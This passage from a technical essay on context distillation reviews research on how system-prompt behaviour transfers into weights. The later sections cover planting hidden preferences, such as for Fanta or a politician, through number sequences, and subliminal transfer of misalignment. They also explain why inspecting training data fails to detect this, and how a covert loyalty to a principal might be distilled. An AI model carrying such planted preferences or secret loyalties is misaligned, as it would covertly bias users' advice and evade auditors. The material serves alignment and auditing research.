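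Distilled models also tend to do worse than prompted ones when the prompt is full of facts. *Encode Once, Answer Many* describes a method that turns documents into adapters. The adapted model answers questions much better than a model without the document, but worse than one with the document in its context.

### Students that outscore their teachers

With short, general system prompts, the result can be the opposite. Ye and colleagues distilled one prompt for giving accurate, well-reasoned answers to medical questions and another for judging whether a text is offensive or hateful. They tested each model on 500 questions from the same collections as the training questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

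| Task and model | Starting model | Prompted model | Off-policy student | On-policy student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Medical, Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Medical, Qwen2.5 7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Safety, Llama 3.1 8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Safety, Llama 3.2 3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Safety, Qwen2.5 7B | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

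Every student scores higher than its teacher. Part of the lead comes from how Ye and colleagues chose the student scores to report. They saved the weights every two steps of a 50-step training run and averaged the test accuracy of the three best versions, whereas the prompted model had only one version. With 500 questions, this selection could easily add a point or two, but it cannot explain the smaller Llama model's lead of almost 14 points on the safety task.

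That model's starting score of 30.7% suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. The questions call for a yes or a no, so guessing would have scored about 50% if the two answers were about equally common. The prompt tells the model how to format its answer, and the student then practised on thousands of questions of the same type, so much of the improvement may be in giving an answer that the scoring program can read. Ye and colleagues offer a related explanation for their experiments with games and mathematics, where the student trains on questions that the original model never had.

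A student can also gain accuracy by becoming more confident than its teacher. Suppose the prompted model gives the right answer to every yes-or-no question a probability of 0.7, and its answers are sampled. It will score 70%. A student that always gives the teacher's more probable answer will score 100%, although its reverse KL divergence from the teacher is 0.36 nats. On-policy distillation favours such students, but that cannot fully explain the gains here, because the off-policy students also outscored their teachers.

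A distilled medical assistant that gets more answers right than the prompted model is welcome, but it is still an unfaithful copy, and with other instructions the difference would be unwelcome. If the test is how often a model names Fanta, a distilled model that names it every time scores higher than a prompted model that names it nine times in ten. A prompt that asks for a slight preference may then produce a strong one, and a developer who reads only the score will mistake this for success. Accuracy also reveals little about whether the distilled model follows the rest of a prompt. The safety prompt tells the model to separate fact from opinion and to consider several sides of an argument, and counting correct yes-or-no answers does not show whether the distilled model's explanations still do either.

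Ye and colleagues tested how distillation affected unrelated abilities, but mostly in models that had absorbed lists of lessons from earlier attempts at a task, not system prompts. After training on lessons about a small navigation game, the off-policy student scored 65.1% on IF-Eval, a standard test of following instructions, and the on-policy student scored 67.1%, compared with 67.3% for the starting model. For system prompts, they distilled the safety prompt into a smaller model and tested it on the medical questions. The on-policy student kept its original medical accuracy, while the off-policy student lost about four points.

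These checks compare the student with the starting model, which is the right comparison for a developer who wants the old abilities intact. Measuring fidelity would require comparing the student with the prompted model, for which Ye and colleagues give no IF-Eval score. If the lessons changed how the prompted model followed unrelated instructions, a faithful student would have changed in the same way.

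### One weight change for every input

A prompt's effect varies with the input. Through attention, a transformer weights each prompt token differently for each later token it processes. A sentence about diabetes may be weighted heavily when the model processes the word "insulin" and hardly at all when it processes "party". The distilled model has no prompt to attend to, so a single fixed change to its weights has to work for every token of every conversation.

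Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, make this difference precise. They consider an attention layer followed by an ordinary feed-forward network, which begins by multiplying its input by a matrix W. Let a be the attention layer's output at a given token without the prompt, and a + δ its output with the prompt. The block will give the same output without the prompt if W + ΔW takes the place of W, where

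ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖².

Multiplying the new matrix by a gives Wa + Wδ, since aᵀa equals ‖a‖². This is W(a + δ), exactly what the network would have computed at this one token with the prompt. The weight change has rank one, so it is simpler than most LoRA adapters, and it is the smallest change to W that reproduces W(a + δ).

The proof requires a to be nonzero. Its simplest form covers a single block without the skip connections that real transformers have. Dherin and colleagues extend it to stacks of blocks with skip connections, which also requires changing a bias vector. In a ten-layer transformer they trained on linear regression, the two computations agreed to within about 10⁻⁶.

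Many current models have no bias vectors, so *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to designs such as Gemma and Llama by changing a scaling vector instead. The proof for Gemma assumes that no component of the feed-forward network's output is zero. In tests on small Gemma 3 models, the modified model without the prompt gave almost exactly the same scores to the possible next tokens as the original model with it.

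Both a and δ belong to a particular token, and Goldwaser and colleagues computed new weights for every token the model generated. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) likewise derives separate changes for different token positions and blocks. Distillation needs a single change M for which Ma = Wδ at every token of every conversation, so these results do not show that a perfect distilled model exists.

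Exceptions make this difficult. Suppose the attention output without the prompt is (1, 0) for a question about soda, (0, 1) for a question about diabetes and (1, 1) for a question about both. If the prompt is "Recommend Fanta, except to people with diabetes", it should produce a push of 1 towards Fanta for the soda question and no push for the other two. But multiplication by the matrix M is linear, so if M gives 1 for (1, 0) and 0 for (0, 1), it must give 1 + 0 = 1 for (1, 1), which is a push towards Fanta where the exception requires none.

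Researchers who want a fixed weight change therefore settle for an approximation. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) and Dherin and colleagues both choose the change with the smallest squared error over a sample of inputs. In the soda example, that change gives a push of 2/3 for the soda question, −1/3 for the diabetes question and 1/3 for the question about both, each wrong by 1/3. The push toward Fanta is now too weak for the soda question, and some of it reaches users who were meant to be exempt. The diabetes question, which has nothing to do with soda, gets a slight push against Fanta.

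Dherin and colleagues tested such a compromise in a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression. When they fitted the compromise to only a few inputs, it worked on those inputs and much less well on new ones. The gap narrowed as they increased the sample to 100 inputs. This is encouraging for distillation, although linear regression in a single layer is much simpler than following a system prompt in a large language model.

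The dependence on the input comes partly from the softmax in attention. Dherin and colleagues show that without the softmax, the prompt's contribution to the attention layer's output is a fixed matrix multiplied by a vector from the current token. In that simplified design, adding the matrix to the attention layer would reproduce the prompt's contribution for every input. With the softmax, each prompt token's attention weight depends on all the other tokens, so the contribution no longer takes this form.

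The theorem proves that for each token there is a weight change with the same effect as the prompt, but not that distillation must fail. Dherin and colleagues say only that their result suggests that a single fixed change cannot, in general, represent a prompt exactly. The soda example concerns one matrix, but distillation can change many layers, and the nonlinear steps between them allow a network to treat "soda and diabetes" as a separate case. The student also has to match only the teacher's output, which it may compute differently. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how much of an exception survives in a large model.

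### Long prompts, exceptions and personas

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from work on policy documents, the long sets of business rules that companies give to AI agents. In *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) generated artificial policies with if-then rules nested one, two or three deep. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 30,000 worked solutions, with a short identifier replacing the policy. In a second version, they first trained the model on paraphrases of the policy, questions about it, demonstrations and simulated cases for the harder rules. The table gives the share of tasks each model completed.

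| Depth of nested rules | Policy in the prompt | Fine-tuned on solutions | With additional policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 78% | 80% |
| 2 | 62% | 42% | 57% |
| 3 | 53% | 36% | 47% |

Ordinary fine-tuning preserved 95% of the prompted model's success rate on rules one level deep, but only about 68% on rules two and three levels deep. The prompted model also follows nested rules less reliably, so the fine-tuned model's success rate on them is lower for both reasons.

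The worked solutions were correct by construction and did not come from the prompted model, so this was not context distillation in the strict sense, and the fine-tuned model could outscore the prompted one. An older model, Qwen2.5-32B, completed 7% of the simplest tasks with the policy in its prompt and 98% after fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues report only one run of each experiment. Still, a student trained on a prompted model's imperfect solutions is unlikely to handle nested rules any better.

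Their experiment on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, was closer to context distillation. Qwen3-32B wrote its own training solutions, and they kept the 282 that succeeded. The model completed 27.0% of the test tasks with the policy in its prompt, 23.5% after fine-tuning alone and 28.7% with the additional policy training. If the test had 115 tasks, which fits the unrounded percentages, the model completed four fewer tasks after fine-tuning alone than with the prompt, and two more with the additional policy training. These differences are too small to show whether the distilled model did better or worse than the prompted one.

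The largest losses appeared when Liu and colleagues changed the task. When they overrode some of the policy's rules, the model completed 53% of tasks with the policy in its prompt, none after fine-tuning on 30,000 solutions, and 25% with the additional policy training. When they substituted a whole new policy, it completed 53%, 0% and 5% respectively. On questions about the policy, the prompted model scored 76 out of 100 and the fine-tuned one scored 0. The fine-tuned model's IF-Eval score barely changed, from 44% to 45%. A model can evidently apply rules that it cannot describe or set aside, and a general test of instruction-following may not reveal this. If the instruction were to favour a brand, asking the model about its instructions would be a poor way to find out what it had learned.

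*Prior-as-Skill* found a similar rigidity in its video models. Training on incomplete sequences put the usual order into the students' weights, but students that had stored much of it did worse when the frames contradicted that order. The more they had gained on short sequences, the more they lost on contradictory ones. In one comparison, 31 of 34 student cases were consistent with the stored order always being active. A model can override a prompt's "usually" when the frames contradict it, but the same knowledge was harder to override once it was in the weights that read the frames.

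Simple working habits survive distillation better, according to *Harness-Zero* (2026). The paper distilled an agent's harness (the tools, stored notes and other software around the model). For each of 18 habits in spreadsheet work, it selected tasks on which the original model showed the habit with the harness but not without it, then counted how often the distilled model showed it too. The distilled model inspected the file before editing in all 32 cases and avoided fragile cell references in all 19. It stopped after delivering the result in 21 of 28 cases, ran a final script in 52 of 75 and read stored formula results in 28 of 43. A score below 100% does not always mean a loss, because the original model might also have skipped the habit on a second attempt. The count also leaves out tasks where the harness did not produce the habit, so it cannot show whether the distilled model has begun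 to act on an instruction where it shouldn't.

There is less evidence on personas. Kujanpää and colleagues mention work from 2022 in which Choi and colleagues distilled prompts that define a persona, using a separately trained model to write the training data. Askell and colleagues distilled fourteen conversations that also define a kind of character, a polite and accurate assistant, and they speculate that repeated distillation might give a model a "pseudo-identity". Their toxicity scores suggest that a persona's general manner carries over well. A persona with exceptions, such as a cheerful assistant that turns serious when a user describes an illness, would be a harder test, because a distilled model could stay cheerful even then and still score almost the same on average.

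## Distilling a fixed preference

A system prompt that names one favourite and makes no exceptions should be among the easiest to distill. Talaei and colleagues distilled two such prompts into Meta's small Llama 3.2 3B model to make test cases for a method of detecting hidden preferences. One told the model to name the owl as its favourite animal, and the other told it to name Fanta as its favourite soda. They picked Fanta because the starting model did not already lean towards it, so any preference would have to come from the training.

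### Training on numbers alone

Each training question gave the student a short sequence of numbers to continue and mentioned no animals or drinks. The student wrote the continuations itself, as usual in on-policy context distillation, but Talaei and colleagues minimised the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This compares each model's predictions with the average of the two models' predictions, so it treats both models alike. They trained all of the student's weights rather than a LoRA adapter.

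The method can work only if a prompt about sodas slightly changes the teacher's probabilities in the middle of a list of numbers. Evidently it does, because the students acquired both preferences.

Talaei and colleagues measured two rates. The preference rate is the share of answers containing the target word ("owl" or "Fanta") across 50 questions on the preference's own topic. The leakage rate is the same share across 60 open-ended questions on other topics. Both rates count any answer containing the word, even a complaint about Fanta. The preference questions ask for the model's own favourites. A model that calls Fanta its favourite might still recommend the cheapest soda to a user who asked for the cheapest, so a high preference rate is only indirect evidence of partiality in advice.

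### Why preference rises before leakage

During training, the preference rate rose steadily while the leakage rate stayed near zero. Talaei and colleagues' explanation is that the shift towards the target word points the same way on every input, so the model learns it early, but the shift has to grow large before the word appears where nobody asked for it.

An example with invented numbers shows why the gap is so wide. Suppose the starting model answers a soda question with "Fanta" 2% of the time, and gives the word a one-in-a-million probability at each token in answers about other topics. Suppose training then raises Fanta's score by the same amount everywhere.

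| Rise in Fanta's score | Names Fanta when asked about soda | Mentions Fanta in an unrelated answer of 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.01% |
| 4 | 53% | 0.5% |
| 8 | 98% | 26% |

Raising the log-odds of "Fanta" by 4 multiplies its odds by about 55. That is enough to make it the usual answer to a question about sodas, but far too little to make it common in answers about gardening. The real gap between the two topics is probably wider, since the prompt asks for Fanta only when the question is about a favourite soda and so should raise the word's odds less in the teacher's other answers.

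Talaei and colleagues took their test models from the stage of training when the preference rate was already high but the leakage rate had not yet changed. More training might therefore have produced higher preference rates than those they report.

### How strong the preference was, and whether it lasted

The student distilled from the prompt that named Fanta had a preference rate of 0.50. A prompted model that followed the instruction would name Fanta every time, so the student fell well short of its teacher, though it differed greatly from the starting model.

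Talaei and colleagues then replaced the names in the prompts with descriptions specific enough to identify the bird or the drink. The owl student reached a preference rate of 0.94 and the Fanta student 0.62. A much longer description of the owl, at 272 tokens, gave 0.82. The teacher had to infer the name from the description, and the student learned the name rather than the description. Even someone who had the prompt would not have found this partiality by searching it for a brand's name.

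The differences between these figures mean little. Scores of 0.50 and 0.62 differ by six answers out of 50, and the models come from different points in training. On another model, Qwen3 4B, the order was reversed, with 0.66 for the owl and 0.82 for Fanta, so brands do not seem harder to plant than animals.

Developers who build on a model often train it further, which might remove a planted preference. Talaei and colleagues tested this by training one of their owl models further on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model's successful answers more probable. The model's accuracy rose from 68.5% to 78.5%, while its preference rate fell from 0.94 to 0.92, a drop of about one answer in fifty.

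This result covers one preference in one model, under conditions that favoured the preference's survival. The run was short, a little more than one pass over 5,000 problems, and it penalised the model for diverging from a reference model. Nothing in the mathematics training discouraged a preference for owls, either. Talaei and colleagues say that a later stage of training could remove a preference, and training on conversations about animals might well do so. But the result shows that training can make a model better at its job and leave a planted preference almost unchanged.

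### What the probabilities carry

Even when the teacher is writing a list of numbers, it assigns some probability to "Fanta" as the next word. If the prompt raises that probability from one in a billion to one in a million, the word will almost certainly not appear in the text, but a student trained to match the teacher's full probabilities will still be trained on the increase.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, measured how much this route contributes. They fine-tuned small teacher models on synthetic documents to favour an animal, such as the bear. The students wrote continuations of ordinary text, and a filter removed any that mentioned the animal or words associated with it. In one experiment, the loss used only the teacher's ten most probable tokens at each position. Bear-related tokens appeared in the bear teacher's top ten more than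 a hundred times as often as in the untrained model's. Removing 43 animal-name tokens from the loss sharply reduced the transfer. Some transfer remained when teacher and student came from the same model, though some related tokens may have stayed in the loss.

Much of the preference therefore reached these students through the probabilities of words that the filter had removed from the text. Training only on sampled text prevents transfer through these probabilities.

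### Subliminal learning

A preference can nevertheless pass through numbers alone. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) prompted a model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned the same starting model on the rest. This student named owls as its favourite animal much more often than before, while a control student trained on numbers from the unprompted model did not acquire the preference. When the teacher is the starting model with a prompt, this is off-policy context distillation with questions unrelated to the prompt.

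Cloud and colleagues found the effect for several animals and trees, and with program code and mathematical reasoning in place of numbers. They also tested a teacher that was broadly misaligned, giving harmful or hostile answers to ordinary questions. They collected its reasoning on mathematics problems and kept only what was correct and looked harmless. Students trained on this reasoning became misaligned too.

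The effect extends beyond harmless subjects like animals. In an independent replication, *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026), Qwen2.5 7B learned preferences for politicians more strongly than for animals. After training on numbers from a teacher prompted to favour Donald Trump, the student named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student. The control students refused to answer 20–25% of the questions about politicians. Students with a planted preference refused less often, so the training had apparently also weakened the model's reluctance to take sides.

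### The theorem

Cloud and colleagues also prove a theorem about why a student should move towards its teacher at all. A simple version uses squared error as the loss. Let both models start from the weights θ₀, and let the teacher's weights then change by a small amount Δ. Near θ₀, this changes the outputs for an input x by about J(x)Δ, where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. A student still at θ₀ differs from the teacher by that amount, and one gradient step of size η changes its weights by

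s = η J(x)ᵀ J(x) Δ.

The student moves the teacher's way if the inner product of s and Δ is positive, and away from the teacher if it is negative. The inner product is

Δ · s = η ‖J(x)Δ‖²,

which is a square multiplied by a positive number and so cannot be negative. Nothing in the argument depends on what x is about. If teacher and student give different outputs for a list of numbers, a small step towards the teacher's outputs on that list is also, in part, a step towards the teacher's weights.

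A model with only two weights, u and v, illustrates this. Suppose its liking for Fanta is u + v and its score for a certain number is u. Training the teacher to like Fanta raises both weights by 0.1, so its liking rises by 0.2 and its score for the number by 0.1. Training the student only to match that score raises u by 0.1 and leaves v unchanged, so its liking for Fanta rises by 0.1, half as much as the teacher's. In a second model, whose random starting weights happened to make the liking v − u, matching the same score would have lowered the liking by 0.1.

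The second model shows why the theorem needs teacher and student to have the same initial weights. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) works through a similar one-step case and uses this assumption to set the two models' derivative matrices equal. The theorem also assumes that the student takes a single, sufficiently small step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) treats the theorem as a local result near the shared starting point, which does not guarantee that later steps in a long training run still move the student in the teacher's direction.

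The version of the argument above also assumes that the teacher and student have different weights. A prompted teacher has the same weights as the student and differs only in its context, so the argument applies only to the extent that some fixed change in the weights would imitate the prompt. Dherin and colleagues' results suggest that such a change exists for each token, but that a single change across many tokens is only approximate. The approximation may be good for an instruction as simple as "prefer owls".

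Moving towards the teacher's weights also doesn't guarantee a noticeable preference. The inner product can be zero or tiny, and in a model with billions of weights a step can go slightly in the teacher's direction and mostly elsewhere. The theorem does show that irrelevant data can have a systematic effect, so the experiments can't be dismissed on the grounds that such an effect is impossible. The size of the effect has to be measured experimentally.

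Cloud and colleagues ran an experiment with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The student learned to classify digits even though it trained on no digit images and none of the teacher's outputs for the ten classes. Hinton and colleagues' student recognised 3s without having trained on any, but it had trained on other digits and the teacher's probabilities for them.

### Where the signal sits in the numbers

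At most positions the teacher would write the same digit with or without the owl prompt, but where two digits are almost equally likely, the prompt can change which one it writes. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measured how much more likely each token in an owl-loving teacher's sequences was under an owl prompt than under a neutral one. On average, the five tokens with the largest differences accounted for about 67% of a sequence's total difference. The paper cites earlier work in which training on such tokens alone preserved the transfer and leaving them out weakened it.

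How often each number occurs may matter too. Tang and colleagues built artificial sequences by drawing each number independently at random, with the same frequencies as the first numbers in the biased teacher's sequences. These sequences kept 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia, a family of small open models, but only 5–36% in OLMo, a second family. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier findings that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data destroys the signal. The signal may therefore lie mainly in the numbers' frequencies for some models and mainly in their order for others.

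*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed direction in the model's internal activations that has roughly the same effect as the prompt. This would explain why a one-word favourite transfers so easily, since a single direction is enough to express it. More complicated beliefs transfer less well. In *Stronger Encoding of Hidden Signals* (2026), number sequences from prompted teachers failed to transmit statements that relate several things, such as a false claim about who runs a company. Sequences from teachers biased with a trained steering vector raised the probability of such statements, but it stayed low.

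### Different models

Cloud and colleagues found that training on numbers written by GPT-4.1 nano passed on a preference to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed preferences to each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same checkpoint. This fits the theorem, which requires both models to start from the same weights.

Later experiments showed that the requirement is less strict. Tang and colleagues trained thousands of students on filtered number sequences and varied what teacher and student had in common. They counted the runs in which the student gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did. The last column gives the median gain in only those runs, so it overstates the typical effect.

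| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

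All of these counts were well above chance, so the effect does not strictly require a shared start. But without one it was usually small, and the strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came from long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

Preferences pass between different models more easily when the student learns from the teacher's full probabilities. Using on-policy distillation, Tang and colleagues found that a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. This is probably due more to what the teacher's probabilities show about the word "bear" than to any hidden code. When the loss excluded the animal names, almost none of the preference passed from a small Pythia model to a larger one.

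Even when teacher and student start from the same model, training on the teacher's numbers hardly changes some students. Van der Weijden and colleagues found a large effect in Qwen, a smaller one in Gemma and almost none in Ministral. The effect was sometimes reversed, with Qwen becoming less likely to name the elephant, the dog or the tiger after training on numbers from teachers with a preference for those animals. *Stronger Encoding of Hidden Signals* found a clear effect of prompted teachers in only one of four models, again a version of Qwen.

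Part of this inconsistency may come from counting a single word. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 animals, 30 cities and 30 colours and found that preferences for similar items rose together, with another item often gaining more than the teacher's favourite. A student might therefore come to prefer birds of prey without choosing owls unusually often.

### LoRA rank and shared context

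*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the whole effect depends on how researchers train the student. The team found that transfer was weak at low LoRA adapter ranks, stronger at middle ranks and weak again at high ones. It disappeared when they trained all the weights.

In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) traced the rise and fall to a flaw in the comparison. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for every rank, but low ranks need larger steps. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest rank and fell as the rank increased. In one comparison on the same data, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, while a student with all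 its weights trained did so 3% of the time. Full fine-tuning also transmitted the preference strongly when given many more distinct examples, so the effect does not depend on LoRA.

Feng and colleagues suggest that a restricted student cannot easily memorise thousands of number sequences, so it learns one simple change that accounts for all of them, the teacher's preference. Adding examples has a similar effect because it makes memorising harder. The owl and Fanta students of Talaei and colleagues acquired the preferences even though all their weights were trained, perhaps because the teacher's full probabilities gave them much more information than sampled numbers would have.

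Nief and colleagues also found that the preference appeared much more often when the test repeated tokens from training. They fine-tuned Qwen on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, keeping Qwen's default system prompt, a line that gives the model's name and maker. At the best rank, the student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when the test included the same line. Without the line, the figure fell to 12.9%, close to the reported baseline of 8.9%. For cat and eagle preferences, switching the adapter on only at the word "Qwen" restored most of the effect.

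The student had learned to link the preference to a cue present throughout training, much as Snell and colleagues' student relied on the kind of text and made little use of the task number. A preference planted this way may appear under one operator's system prompt but not another's, so an auditor who tests a model under a single system prompt could easily miss it. Some transfer did occur with an empty system prompt, where the only shared tokens were the formatting marks around each message, so the dependence on the cue is not absolute.

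### Inspecting the training text

Reading the training data is a poor safeguard against this kind of transfer. Cloud and colleagues inspected many examples by hand and had language models classify them, but neither method reliably found the trait. van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish numbers generated by a model with a preference for pandas from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A dataset with every mention of a brand removed may therefore still transfer a preference for or against that brand.

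Readers can detect a preference more easily when the training data is prose. Feng and colleagues describe a variant called phantom transfer, in which a teacher with a preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, answers ordinary instructions. A filter removes answers that mention the target of the preference, and a language model that knows the target also looks for subtler signs. Students trained on the remaining answers still acquire the preference, even when they come from a different model family than the teacher. Later investigation found faint traces of the preference in the text, and people and language models could often identify them.

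An auditor with access to the right starting model can also learn things from a dataset of numbers that no human reader could. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that approximately recovers the teacher's prompt from the data, even when the data had hardly changed the student. *Stronger Encoding of Hidden Signals* kept the starting model's weights fixed and trained a single steering vector on the suspect numbers. With that vector added, the model often described the bias in words, at least when the teacher's bias had come from a steering vector.

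What a student learns depends on more than the contents of the data. Feng and colleagues conclude that an audit of synthetic data should consider how developers will use it, because the same data can have little effect under one training method and a strong effect under another. The effect also depends on the student. Tang and colleagues found that some versions of a model were good teachers but poor students, so a harmless result with one version does not show that the data is safe for the next.

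In the experiment with owls and Fanta, an auditor would have learned even less from the text. The student generated all the number sequences, and the preference came from the teacher's probabilities, which do not appear in the text. To find the preference, an auditor would have needed those probabilities or the system prompt that was in the teacher's context when it computed them.

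## Distilling loyalty to a principal

Talaei and colleagues distilled prompts that named or described what the student had to learn to say. A prompt for loyalty states a goal instead. For example, a system prompt might instruct a model to advance a certain senator's interests without listing any specific actions. In every conversation, the prompted model then has to work out whether the senator has anything at stake and which answer would help her. It might advise a journalist to spend another week checking a story that would embarrass the senator, or remind a wavering donor of a deadline.

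A model prompted to prefer Fanta uses the same word whenever a favourite soda comes up. If it is prompted to be loyal to a senator, its answers differ from one situation to the next, and all they have in common is that they help the senator. The prompted model can read its goal in every conversation, but the distilled model has to give the same answers without the prompt, including in situations its training data didn't cover.

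### How a loyalty differs from a backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden link between a trigger, such as an odd phrase, and a fixed response. Whoever plants it chooses both in advance and can test it by typing the phrase. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* uses two scales, one for how freely the model chooses its acts and one for how widely the loyalty is active, from a single password to every conversation that might offer an opportunity. A backdoor is narrow on both scales, while the senator's prompt is broad on both. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* lists broad loyalty, in which a model pursues a hidden goal all the time without a password, as one of its three main concerns. Nobody can verify this kind of loyalty by typing a phrase, because there is no list of the acts it could produce.

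What a student has to learn also depends heavily on the form the loyalty takes. The forum analysis *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* describes a model that works out what its principal wants and promotes it, one that works harder or drops its usual limits for requests it attributes to the principal, and one that merely thinks too highly of the principal. Excessive admiration is close to a planted preference, and a student could probably learn it from examples of praise. Promoting the principal's interests requires more, because the model has to know what they are.

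Suppose the principal cares about animal welfare. A model might promote animal welfare because it values animals itself, or because the principal does. The same analysis counts only the second model as loyal. The distinction matters for distillation because the two models act alike until the principal loses interest in animals.

Even the phrase "advance her interests" is ambiguous. The model could obey the senator's instructions or serve her deeper values, and it could judge what serves them by her beliefs or its own. Her wishes may also conflict, or change after training. A prompted model settles these questions as they come up, perhaps inconsistently, so there is no perfectly defined loyalty to distill. The fair standard for the distilled model is what the prompted model would do in the same situation.

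### The argument from acts to goals

The case for doubting that loyalty survives distillation has three premises:

1. Training shows the student only what the prompted model does in a sample of situations.
2. Many dispositions would produce the same acts in those situations.
3. Nothing in the training favours loyalty over the other dispositions that fit.

If all three are true, a student can match its teacher throughout training without acquiring the goal. Suppose the senator is campaigning for a new bridge, and the prompted model speaks well of her and of the bridge in every training conversation. At least four dispositions would lead a student to do the same. The table shows how a student with each disposition would behave in two situations that the training did not include.

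| Disposition | A party colleague comes under attack | The senator turns against the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Habit of praising the senator and the bridge | Stays neutral | Praises the bridge |
| Support for her party | Defends the colleague | Follows the party's position |
| Commitment to the bridge | Stays neutral | Praises the bridge |
| Loyalty to the senator | Defends the colleague if that helps her | Criticises the bridge |

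These two situations still do not distinguish a habit of praise from a commitment to the bridge. The number of possible patterns doubles with each kind of situation left out of training. If there are 20 kinds, and the model either helps the senator or stays neutral in each, training on 12 leaves 2⁸ = 256 possible patterns for the other eight.

Few people would deny that many dispositions fit a finite set of acts, but this does not settle the matter. Many rules also fit the examples from which a model learns addition, yet such models often correctly add numbers they have never seen. People disagree about what the student model receives besides acts, and about which of the fitting dispositions training tends to produce.

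### What the student receives besides acts

Short sampled answers show the student little more than the teacher's acts. But if the teacher reasons in writing before it answers, and the developer keeps that reasoning, the training text may state the goal outright. When the loss uses full probabilities, the student also learns how likely the teacher was to choose other words. In experiments by Cloud and colleagues, students picked up a teacher's preference from number sequences that showed no relevant act.

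*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) tested whether a trait more complicated than a favourite animal can pass this way. The teachers were 14 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a hidden behaviour in its weights. One was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Earlier training had taught the teachers to deny their behaviours. The students started from the same Llama model and trained on the teachers' answers to ordinary chat requests.

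Prasanna and colleagues then questioned the models about themselves. Under the most insistent system prompt, the teachers' answers revealed their hidden behaviour about 22% of the time and the students' about 65%. The students' figure is somewhat generous because it is the highest from any stage of training, but a student trained on a teacher with no hidden behaviour scored at most 1.5% on 12 of the 14 behaviours.

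In a separate comparison that used only sampled text, Prasanna and colleagues deleted every answer in which a grading model detected the hidden behaviour, and admissions did not change significantly. One teacher became increasingly peppy as a conversation went on, which a single reply cannot demonstrate. Its student still described this behaviour in more than 80% of answers under the most direct prompt.

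These results are strong evidence that a student can learn more than the actions it sees, but weaker evidence that it acquires a goal, because Prasanna and colleagues measured what the students said about their behaviour. A model could describe a tilt towards Russia without showing one. The teachers had also learned the behaviour from documents that described it, so it was in their weights. A teacher with the same behaviour only in its prompt might pass on less.

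The result depended heavily on how closely the models were related. A student built on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B admitted the behaviours only 18% of the time after the same training. In another experiment by Prasanna and colleagues, an animal preference passed readily from a Qwen model to a Llama model, which they suspect happened because the trait is much simpler. Context distillation normally starts teacher and student from the same model, which is the more favourable arrangement.

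### Which disposition training produces

An agent can perform well in training and then competently pursue the wrong goal in new situations. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the established term for this, goal misgeneralisation, and distinguishes it from a failure of ability. An example would be a student that skilfully defends the bridge after the senator has turned against it.

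More training on conversations of the same kind does not help. A rough Bayesian model shows why, although neural networks do not literally learn this way. Suppose that, before any training, a fixed habit of praise is ten times as likely an outcome as loyalty. Conversations in which both dispositions predict the same answer leave the odds at 10 to 1, whether there are a hundred or a million. The odds change when the senator's interests call for silence and the teacher stays silent. If silence has a probability of 0.9 under loyalty and 0.1 under the habit, each such conversation multiplies the odds in favour of loyalty by 9, so three of them turn 10 to 1 against into about 73 to 1 in favour.

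*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls training situations that separate a true goal from a proxy "distinguishing". The method it studies requires the developer to be able to train in such situations and to have a signal that reliably favours the true goal in them. Context distillation is unusually well suited to providing that signal, because a developer can invent a conversation in which praise would hurt the senator and record what the prompted model does. However, the quality of the signal is limited by the prompted model's understanding, and the developer still has to think of the right conversations.

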